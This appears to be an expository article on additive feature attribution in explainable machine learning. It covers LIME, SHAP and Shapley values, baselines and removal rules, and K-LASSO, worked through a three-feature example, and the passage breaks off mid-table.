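# Additive feature attribution as a common form for explanation methods, including gradient saliency

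## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that describe how the features bear on a single output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The weights for sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the weight for the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare these weights with medical knowledge before deciding whether to trust the prediction.

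Feature attribution applies to a trained model and does not change its parameters. It concerns only the relation between the model's inputs and outputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to training examples, and component attribution, which traces it to neurons or layers.

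### The model and its features

Feature attribution treats a model as a function f that takes an input x (a list of d numbers x1, ..., xd) and returns a single number f(x). Classifiers usually return more than one number; an image classifier with a thousand classes, for example, returns a thousand scores. The person who wants an explanation therefore picks one score, most often that of the top-ranked class, and f is the function that returns only that score.

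The attribution also depends on whether f is a raw score or a probability. Classifiers commonly convert their raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of "dog" can rise only because the score of "cat" fell. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw class score to generate images that maximise a network's output for a class. It also used this score to explain single images.

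A feature is a unit of the input to which an explanation assigns a number. In a table of patients, it is a column, such as age or blood sugar. Images and text can be divided into features in more than one way. A network may read an image as three colour values per pixel, while the explanation scores superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. A text classifier may work on embeddings, which are long vectors that represent words, while the explanation scores whole words. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent superpixels can explain that label, because the sepia tone is not located in any particular patch.

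### Changing a feature slightly, or removing it

Most attribution methods alter the input and record what happens to the output. They differ first of all in the size of the alteration.

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi is the rate at which the output changes when xi moves by a tiny amount and every other feature stays fixed. If the derivative is 3 at some input, then raising xi by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of all d partial derivatives. For a neural network, computing the whole gradient takes only one backward pass through the layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method that perturbs features one by one needs a number of model runs that grows with d.

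The other kind of alteration removes a feature. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input; a function of three numbers, for example, needs all three. A mask z is a list of zeros and ones that records which features stay (1) and which are removed (0). A removal rule then determines what replaces the removed features, which turns the mask into a complete input for f.

The simplest removal rule replaces the value xi of each removed feature with the value bi from a baseline, a fixed reference input b. The other features keep their values, so entry i of the altered input is zi·xi + (1 − zi)·bi. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition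 and advise developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero.

But a baseline value can have its own meaning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a health model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so a baseline of zero is not a neutral stand-in for "no information". Integrated gradients multiplies each score by the distance between the feature and its baseline, so it would give blood sugar a score of zero for a patient whose blood sugar really was zero. Black pixels also get a score of zero when the baseline is a black image, even if they make up the object in the picture.

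*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues how 26 explanation methods remove features. Some replace features with zeros or grey pixels. Others blur part of the image, or fill the gap with many samples from the data and average the model's outputs. A stricter version uses only samples compatible with the remaining features, which avoids impossible combinations but is harder to compute. A few methods train a separate model for each set of features. Covert and colleagues object that blurring does not fully remove features, because the blurred patch still depends on the pixels it replaces.

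### From numbers to a heatmap or a short list

The scores form a list φ1, ..., φd, whatever procedure produces them. A large positive score is usually taken to mean that the feature raised the output, a large negative score that it lowered the output, and a score near zero that it made little difference.

Fifty thousand scores are too many to read as numbers, so the scores for an image are normally shown as a heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each colour value, took the largest magnitude among the three colours of each pixel, and arranged the results in the shape of the original picture. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* instead adds up the scores of a pixel's colour channels, takes the absolute value, and caps the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the colour scale. Both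 methods discard the sign, so a bright pixel may have lowered the class score.

Heatmaps are also used for text. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that scores each input token (a word or piece of a word) for its influence on the text a language model generates, and displays the scores as an interactive heatmap. Users can choose gradient saliency, integrated gradients, or occlusion, which blanks out part of the input and measures the change in output.

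An attribution can be shown as a short list of features instead of a heatmap. Ribeiro and colleagues limit each explanation to at most K features. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The weighted words listed for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A reader could see from the list that the classifier relied on irrelevant words, but could not see this from its accuracy.

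### An example with three features

A function of three features is small enough to examine completely:

f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3, at the input x = (4, 1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0, 0).

Feature 1 contributes its own value regardless of the others. Features 2 and 3 have an effect only together, which is called an interaction. With three features there are eight masks. For instance, to keep features 1 and 3, we run the function on (4, 0, 1), which gives 4 + 2·0·1 = 4.

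| Features kept | Mask z | Input to f | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| all | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | 6 |

These eight outputs contain everything that removing features under the zero baseline can reveal about this prediction. An attribution compresses them into three numbers. With d features there are 2^d masks, so the compression becomes far more severe as d grows. Twenty features have more than a million masks.

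### Which feature matters most?

Feature 1 seems the most important, because removing it lowers the output from 6 to 2, a loss of 4, while removing either feature 2 or feature 3 alone lowers it by only 2. But the three losses add up to 8, more than the whole output. Removing either feature 2 or feature 3 eliminates the product 2·x2·x3, so the total counts that product twice.

It is equally reasonable to start from the baseline and add a single feature. Feature 1 then contributes 4, and the other two contribute nothing, because neither factor of the product has any effect alone. These gains add up to 4 and leave out the interaction. Covert and colleagues find both calculations in established methods. Occlusion scores a feature by how much is lost when only that feature is removed, and a common technique for choosing a model's inputs scores each candidate by what it achieves by itself.

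The partial derivatives reverse the ranking. At x they are 1 for feature 1, 2·x3 = 2 for feature 2 and 2·x2 = 2 for feature 3, so a small change to feature 1 has the least effect of the three. The scores also depend on the baseline. If 4 is an ordinary value for feature 1, an analyst might prefer the baseline (4, 0, 0). Removing feature 1 then means replacing 4 with 4, so its score is zero.

| Way of scoring | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
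|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the feature alone goes, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain when the feature alone is present, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial derivative at x | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss when the feature alone goes, baseline (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Every row is calculated correctly for the same function at the same input. The rows differ because the question doesn't specify what the input is compared with, how large a change counts, or which other features are present when the change happens. Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* from an even smaller function, x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients divides the credit equally under the baseline (0, 0) and gives all of it to x2 under the baseline (1, 0). They consider each answer valid for its baseline and say that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

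Attribution methods also disagree outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean identical rankings). Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that disagreement on this scale shows the methods cannot all be formalizing the same intuitive idea of importance. They contrast this divergence with the history of computability. Mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several quite different definitions of computability and then proved them equivalent, which is a reason to think the definitions captured the intuitive idea.

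*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a further ambiguity in text generation. A language model writes one token at a time, and each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. Someone explaining the next token should therefore expect earlier generated tokens to receive high scores, because they are inputs at that step. The same method produces a different attribution map when the question is how the user's prompt shaped the answer.

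### How the methods came to share a form

The use of gradients to explain single predictions goes back at least to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), which defined the explanation of a two-class prediction as the gradient of the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks in 2013 and called the results saliency maps. They started from a linear model, where the size of a coefficient shows how much its pixel matters, and treated the gradient as the coefficients of a linear approximation to the network near the image. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs for masked versions of the input. A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a formula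 of the form g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + ... + φd·zd, and proposed SHAP, which uses game theory to choose the weights φi. Plain gradient saliency was not among the six. In an appendix to *PGM-Explainer*, Vu and Thai (2020) wrote it as an additive method that selects a fixed number of nodes in a graph neural network, which makes predictions from nodes and the links between them. They were criticizing additive methods, because they considered linear formulas a poor match for networks whose features depend on one another.

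*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-based scores for a language model's input tokens. In token-deletion tests, two of these scores outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Describing such different procedures with one formula raises two questions. The first is what the mask, the weights and the size limit each contribute, and how a gradient fits a formula about keeping and removing features when computing it removes nothing. The second is whether fitting the formula is any evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the model's behaviour for the given input. The scores 4, 2, 2 and the scores 1, 2, 2 can both serve as weights in an additive formula for the prediction f(4, 1, 1) = 6, but the first set ranks feature 1 highest and the second ranks it lowest.

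## The additive explanation model and how its weights are fitted

The additive formula allows both of these sets of scores because it puts very few constraints on its numbers. Lundberg and Lee reached the formula by treating an explanation as a second model, g, which is simple enough to read and is used in place of f. A year earlier, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) had proposed an additive representation that several explanation methods share.

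### Definition 1 and the map back to inputs

Definition 1 in the 2017 paper covers every method whose explanation model is a linear function of zeros and ones:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + ... + φd·zd

Here z is a mask and the φ's are real numbers. The offset φ0 is the value of g when the mask removes every feature. Keeping feature i adds φi to the value of g, whichever other features the mask keeps.

Comparing g with f requires the removal rule, which Lundberg and Lee write as a map h_x from masks to inputs. The subscript shows that the map is specific to one input x, and h_x must map the mask of all ones to x. For example, if a text classifier counts words and "host" occurs three times in a post, h_x turns a 1 in the mask entry for "host" into a count of three and a 0 into a count of zero.

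The mask is often much shorter than the input. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives the example of a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels divided into four squares. The model takes 65,536 numbers as input, but the mask has four entries, and blacking out squares produces only 16 different pictures. Shapley values, discussed below, depend only on f's outputs for those 16 pictures.

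Definition 1 does not state how closely g must follow f, so any d + 1 numbers make an additive explanation model, even numbers drawn at random. Lundberg and Lee add that local methods try to keep g(z) close to f(h_x(z)) for masks near the mask of all ones, but the definition does not require this. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more strictly, only for methods whose scores add up to a specific value, such as the model's prediction. The looser sense matters here because several well-known ways of choosing weights fail the stricter one.

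### How six methods match the definition

Lundberg and Lee identified, for each of six published methods, what a zero in the mask represents and where the weights come from.

| Method | What a 0 in the mask stands for | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A word count of zero, or a superpixel filled with the average of its neighbours | Regression on the model's outputs for masked inputs |
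| DeepLIFT | A reference value that the user chooses | Differences from the reference, passed back through the network's layers |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The value zero | The DeepLIFT procedure with all reference activations at zero |
| Shapley regression values | A model trained without the feature | Average change in prediction between models trained with and without it |
| Shapley sampling values | Values sampled from the training data | The same average, estimated from a sample and without retraining |
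| Quantitative Input Influence | Nearly the same as in Shapley sampling values | A sampling estimate that its designers developed independently |

Some methods fit the additive form more closely than others. LIME explicitly constructs g as a linear function of the mask. DeepLIFT produces one contribution per input without constructing g, and these contributions sum to f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference input. Lundberg and Lee construct g from DeepLIFT's output by labeling the contributions φ1 to φd and setting φ0 = f(r). This g equals f at x and at r, but DeepLIFT does not check g against f on the masks in between.

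To remove features, the Shapley regression values method trains a separate model on every subset of the features, so a mask selects a model as well as an input. The scores therefore describe the whole family of models, not only the deployed one.

### What the formula does not assume

The explanation g can be a sum even when the model f is not. The running example f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 contains a product, but an analyst can still fit g to its eight outputs, just as one can fit a straight line to curved data. The fit may be poor, but the analyst can compute the error. If f(h_x(z)) is a sum over the mask, g can match it exactly.

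The formula also implies nothing about whether the features are statistically independent. Features are dependent if they tend to vary together in the data, whereas they interact if the effect of one on the model's output changes with the value of another. Either can occur without the other. A model that returns x1 and ignores x2 has no interaction even if x2 is always a copy of x1, and the product x2·x3 is an interaction even if every combination of the two values is equally common in the data.

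Both assumptions appear in Lundberg and Lee's paper, which is one source of the confusion, but they enter at a later step, as optional shortcuts for computing outputs when features are missing. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a mask as the average prediction over inputs that share the kept values, which is hard to estimate. If the features are independent, one can draw the missing values from the data without regard to the kept ones. If the model is also linear, one can replace each missing value with the feature's mean and run the model once. A fixed baseline requires neither shortcut, because one can compute f(4, 0, 1) by running the model on that input.

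### LIME's fitting objective

LIME chooses g by minimising a sum of two terms:

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The first term, L, measures how badly g matches f near x. The second, Ω, penalizes complexity. For linear explanations, Ω may be the number of non-zero weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to limit the number of words or superpixels.

To compute L, LIME samples masks by drawing at random how many features to keep and then which ones. Drawing the number first makes masks that keep very few or nearly all features common, even though most possible masks keep about half. LIME turns each mask into an input and runs the model on it, so it needs no access to the model's internals. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. A prediction by Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

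Each sample then receives a weight from a proximity kernel, a function that shrinks as the altered input z moves away from x:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance (the paper uses cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images), and σ sets the kernel's width. With a small σ, only the closest samples get much weight. L is the sum, over all samples, of the kernel weight times the squared difference between the model's output and g's. Apart from the penalty, this is weighted least squares, the standard method for fitting a line when some points should count more than others.

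The simplest version uses each of the example's eight masks once, counts them equally and applies no penalty. The best-fitting offset is then −0.5 and the weights are 4, 1 and 1. Because every mask occurs once, each feature's weight is the average output with the feature kept minus the average output with it removed. The four masks that keep feature 2 give outputs of 0, 4, 2 and 6, which average 3. The four that remove it give 0, 4, 0 and 4, which average 2, so φ2 = 3 − 2 = 1.

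| Features kept | f | g = −0.5 + 4·z1 + z2 + z3 | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| all | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The fit is off by exactly 0.5 on every mask. No other linear function of the mask has a smaller total squared error, but because least squares treats x as one data point among eight, the fit does not match the prediction it is supposed to explain. It gives 5.5 for x, where f gives 6.

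The fitted offset and weights depend on the kernel's width, σ. Let D² be the number of removed features and let σ = 1. A mask then loses about 63 percent of its weight with each further feature it removes, and the best fit has an offset of about −1.07 and weights of about 4, 1.46 and 1.46. As σ shrinks towards zero, the offset approaches −2 and the weights approach 4, 2 and 2. The score of feature 2 can therefore lie anywhere between 1 and 2, depending on the choice of σ, while the score of feature 1, which is not part of the product, is 4 for every σ.

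Ribeiro and colleagues write g as a weighted sum without an offset, so g must be zero when every feature is absent. With this restriction, the equally weighted fit gives feature weights of 3.75, 0.75 and 0.75, for a total of 5.25 at x.

Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's kernel, loss and penalty are heuristic choices. They proposed starting from the properties that weights should have and deriving the weights from those properties.

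### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

*Local accuracy* requires g to equal f at the input under explanation, so φ0 + φ1 + ... + φd = f(x) when every feature is present. This alone barely constrains the weights, because any set of weights can satisfy it with a suitable offset φ0. Van Batenburg's version of the property also requires φ0 to equal the model's output for the empty mask, and Lundberg and Lee impose the same requirement in their regression theorem. With a fixed baseline, the weights φ1, ..., φd must then sum to f(x) − f(baseline), a condition other authors call completeness.

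*Missingness* requires a weight of zero for any feature that is absent from x, such as a vocabulary word that does not occur in the post. It has no effect when every feature is present. All six methods in the table satisfy it.

*Consistency* requires that if, for every mask, adding feature i changes a second model's output by at least as much as it changes the first model's, then feature i has at least as large a weight in the explanation of the second model. For instance, replacing x1 + 2·x2·x3 with x1 + 3·x2·x3 raises the effect of adding feature 2 from 2 to 3 when feature 3 is present and leaves it at 0 otherwise, so a consistent method must not lower the weight of feature 2.

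### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee prove in Theorem 1 of their paper that only one set of weights has all three properties. Lloyd Shapley introduced these weights in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team members, and the model's output for a mask is what the members that the mask includes earn together.

Adding features one at a time to an empty mask can change the output at each step, and the size of each change depends on the order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders, of which there are six for three features.

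| Order of adding | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 4 in every order. Whichever of features 2 and 3 is added later completes the product and adds the full 2. Each is later in half of the orders, so each averages 1. Every row sums to 6 because its contributions make up the full change from f(0, 0, 0) = 0 to f(4, 1, 1) = 6, so the averages also sum to 6.

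Grouping the orders by the set S of features that come before feature i gives the usual formula:

φi = sum over all S without i of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f_x(S with i) − f_x(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and f_x(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are kept. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Theorem 1 contains a misprint in this formula. Van Batenburg gives a case with an output of 2 where the weights from the printed formula add up to 1.

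Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two stories. In one, a sickness score is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is 1, the average of a gain of 5 when it is added first and a loss of 3 when it is added second. In the other story, three men share a prize of one dollar for each question the best of them answers correctly, and their scores are 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that Shapley values match a common sense of fair division, at least in stories with two or three contributors. The participants already knew the rules that produced the outputs, so the study did not test whether Shapley values help people learn what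 an unfamiliar model does.

### A missing condition

Theorem 1 is false as Lundberg and Lee state it. It builds on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives the conditions of Young's theorem as efficiency, strong monotonicity and symmetry. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy, and strong monotonicity corresponds to consistency. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who contribute equally to every group. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was redundant for explanations because it followed from consistency.

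The table of orders shows that consistency does not imply symmetry. The first row alone, which adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3, gives them weights of 4, 0 and 2. These sum to 6, and the method is consistent because each weight is the effect of adding a feature to one fixed mask. But features 2 and 3 are interchangeable in f and have the same value at x, yet their weights are 0 and 2. The comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* proves more generally that any weighted average of the rows has the properties listed in Theorem 1. It traces the mistake to a line of the proof that tacitly assumes the names of the features cannot affect the explanation. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample with two features, then proves a corrected theorem that adds symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to features present in x. Sarpong and Commey still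 repeat the original version in their 2026 survey.

Adding symmetry repairs the mathematics, and the requirement is easy to accept because most people would want interchangeable features to receive equal scores. The comment nonetheless describes cases where weighting the orders unequally is reasonable. In its example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. Learning about a fever raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.20 if the analyst learns of it first, but only from 0.96 to 0.99 after a positive swab test. If clinics almost always check for fever before they take a swab, an average that gives equal weight to the swab-first orders understates what the fever check contributes in practice.

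### KernelSHAP

Averaging over orders is expensive. The exact Shapley value needs the model's output for all 2^d masks, and Chen and colleagues note that the computation is NP-hard in general. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem offers a way around this by linking Shapley values to LIME. If one drops the penalty, keeps the squared loss and replaces the proximity kernel with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k)·k·(d − k) ],

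then weighted least squares returns exactly the Shapley values. In this formula k is the number of features that the mask keeps, and C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. A footnote in the paper credits an equivalent result to econometrics, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, attribute it to Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

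For the empty mask and the full mask, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so g must equal f exactly on both. In the example, this means φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 + φ3 = 6. The other six masks all have weight 1/3, so the fit reduces to ordinary least squares under those two constraints. The solution is φ1 = 4, φ2 = 1 and φ3 = 1, which matches the table of orders.

With more features, the weights become very uneven. For 15 features, a mask that keeps one feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. The kernel is symmetric, so a mask that removes one feature has the same large weight. LIME's kernel instead gives a mask that keeps one feature out of 15 very little weight, because the resulting input is far from x. KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on the theorem, gives that mask as much weight as a mask that removes only one. Its explanations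 are local in that they concern the prediction for x, but they depend heavily on how the model behaves when nearly all of x's features are removed.

In practice, KernelSHAP samples masks instead of evaluating all of them. Lundberg and Lee compared it with Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling to reach similar accuracy. LIME's scores differed markedly from the Shapley values in some cases, as expected, because its regression uses a different kernel.

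### What removing a feature means

Even with symmetry added, the theorem determines a unique set of weights only for a given removal rule. Each rule gives its own table of outputs for the masks, and therefore its own Shapley values. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms that estimate Shapley values for explanations and sort them partly by how they remove features.

With a fixed baseline, the scores can depend on an arbitrary coding of the data. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender among its inputs. With a baseline of all zeros, being male has a score of 0 if male is coded as 0, but an equivalent model in which male is coded as 1 gives being male a score of −10 for the same person.

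*Interventional* removal, which many authors call marginal, keeps the chosen features at their values in x, fills in the others from many rows of the data instead of a single baseline, and averages the outputs. The resulting Shapley values are the average of those computed with each row as the baseline. If half of the rows in the running example were (0, 0, 0) and half were (4, 0, 0), the scores would be (2, 1, 1), the average of (4, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and they would be added to an average output of 2.

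*Conditional* removal replaces the removed values only with values that occur together with the kept ones. If the mask keeps a patient's weight and removes the body mass index, this rule averages over the body mass indices of people with that weight. *DynSHAP* (2026), which applies both rules to survival predictions, describes the interventional question as what the model would predict "if we intervened on feature X". The conditional question is what the model would predict for a realistic case with that value of X.

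The two rules agree when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues give an example where the features are dependent and the rules disagree. Their model returns x1 and ignores x2. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data x2 always equals x1. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Under interventional removal, feature 1 gets the whole 0.5 and feature 2 gets nothing. Under conditional removal, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so keeping feature 2 alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, as keeping feature 1 alone does. Each feature therefore gets 0.25.

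Janzing and colleagues regard the second answer as a mistake, because it can give a non-zero score to a feature the model doesn't use. In their view, an explanation should treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and describe how the output changes when someone sets them by hand. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. They note that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional rule but approximate it with the interventional one, so the software computes the quantity that Janzing and colleagues consider right.

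They also ran experiments with linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional scores were much closer to this standard. But for a linear model this standard is the interventional Shapley value, so the experiments could hardly have favoured the other rule. The experiments measure how much the two rules differ, and the case for the interventional rule depends on the causal argument.

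*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers welcome credit for features that act only through others, and calls the disagreement over such credit the "indirect influence" debate. For example, a lender's model may never read an applicant's ethnicity but still track it through the postcode. Conditional scores can reveal this link, whereas interventional scores give ethnicity a zero. Interventional removal also runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 in the example above. This is harmless for a model that ignores x2, but a model that reads both features may behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training data.

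Conditional removal is also harder to carry out. Chen and colleagues point out that any dataset will contain very few people who are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so averaging over them requires a further model of how the features vary together. They recommend interventional scores for learning how the model computes its output and conditional scores for learning what information it depends on. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the choice between the rules is still unsettled, although recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the interventional one.

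Both sides can appeal to the Shapley properties, because these hold for the table of outputs that a removal rule creates. Under the conditional rule, keeping feature 2 changes the numbers in that table, and a score of 0.25 is correct for the table. No theorem about tables can establish whether that score is also correct for f.

### Several sets of weights for one prediction

Occlusion scores each feature by how much the model's output drops when that feature alone is removed. It takes only d + 1 runs of the model, with no regression or averaging over orders. In the example, its scores of 4, 2 and 2 sum to 8, so with an offset of 0 the explanation model predicts 8 at x, where f is 6. An offset of −2 corrects that prediction, but the explanation model then predicts −2 for the empty mask, where f is 0. LIME's regression approaches this second version as its kernel narrows, because the fit comes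 to depend only on x and the three masks that remove a single feature.

The following are all additive explanation models of f(4, 1, 1) = 6 under the baseline (0, 0, 0). The last column gives each model's mean squared error over the eight masks.

| Way of choosing the weights | Offset | Weights | g at x | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, equal weights | −0.5 | 4, 1, 1 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
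| Least squares, proximity kernel with σ = 1 | −1.07 | 4, 1.46, 1.46 | 5.86 | 0.37 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| One fixed order (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 4, 0, 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Occlusion, offset −2 | −2 | 4, 2, 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Occlusion, offset 0 | 0 | 4, 2, 2 | 8 | 3 |

Shapley values are exact at x but have twice the average error of plain least squares. A linear function of three mask entries has four parameters and cannot reproduce all eight outputs of a model that contains a product, so every method trades accuracy on some masks for accuracy on others. Occlusion with an offset of −2 matches six of the eight outputs exactly and misses the other two.

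The first and third rows have the same weights only because the example has no term more complicated than a product of two features. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), Shapley values give each feature 1/3. Equally weighted least squares gives each feature 1/4 with an offset of −1/4, so it predicts 0.5 when the output is 1.

The additive form therefore allows several incompatible sets of weights for a single prediction, even when the model, input and baseline are fixed. A reader who sees only that feature 3 has a score of 2 cannot tell whether the model's output would fall by 2 without it, or whether feature 3 was given credit that belongs equally to feature 2 because it came last in a fixed order.

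## Limiting an explanation to a few features

None of these ways of choosing weights limits the length of an explanation. If a classifier reads 300 different words, the explanation can have up to 300 weights. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone can understand a prediction from hundreds of weights, even if each one is easy to read, so they cap the number of features at K.

### The size limit as a penalty

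Ribeiro and colleagues impose this size limit through LIME's complexity penalty, Ω(g), which takes only two values:

Ω(g) = 0 if at most K weights are non-zero, and Ω(g) = ∞ otherwise.

An explanation with more than K features has an infinite penalty, so it is never the minimum, however well it fits. Adding features up to that limit carries no penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 when they explained the Inception network's predictions with superpixels. They kept K constant but suggested that it could vary with how much a user can handle.

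The right value of K depends on the reader. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, cite psychological studies in which people held about seven items in short-term memory but could handle only four or five that interact. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, simulated a reader with limited attention, using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. An algorithm showed the reader up to ten features of each home, and the reader filled in the rest from general knowledge of the market. Choosing the features separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with a fixed list. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price, because some true facts about an unusual home mislead a reader who interprets them in the usual way. The simulated reader was a formula that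 took feature values as input instead of weights, so the experiment supports choosing features case by case but does not determine K for an attribution.

### K-LASSO

For a given set of K features, least squares quickly finds the best weights. Choosing the features is harder, because a post with 100 different words contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. This problem, called best subset selection or sparse regression, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore approximate the solution with a procedure they call K-LASSO.

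K-LASSO begins with the Lasso, a form of regression that replaces the infinite penalty with λ·(|φ1| + ... + |φd|). When λ is large, all the weights are zero. As λ shrinks, features get non-zero weights, usually one at a time. This sequence of solutions is called the Lasso path. K-LASSO follows it until K features have non-zero weights, then discards those weights and fits new ones by least squares, using only those K features.

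The running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (4, 1, 1), shows why the refit is necessary. With all eight masks counted equally, the least-squares weights are 4, 1 and 1. Adding the Lasso penalty to the mean squared error lowers each weight by 2λ until it reaches zero, so at λ = 0.5 the weights are 3, 0 and 0. The Lasso selects feature 1 but understates its effect. For K = 1, refitting with only that feature restores its weight to 4, with an offset of 0.5.

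Refitting corrects the weights but not a poor choice of features. She (2025) objects in *Beyond Additivity* that the Lasso often picks the wrong features when features are correlated. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which selection and shrinkage together greatly reduced the Lasso's fit. Ordinary least squares explained 84 percent of the variance in the outcome, a regression that penalised the number of non-zero weights explained 81 percent, and the Lasso explained 25 percent.

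### Three operations that go by the name of selection

"Selecting K features" can refer to three different calculations.

| Operation | What it does | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse fitting | Fits g with at most K non-zero weights | The match between g and f over many masks |
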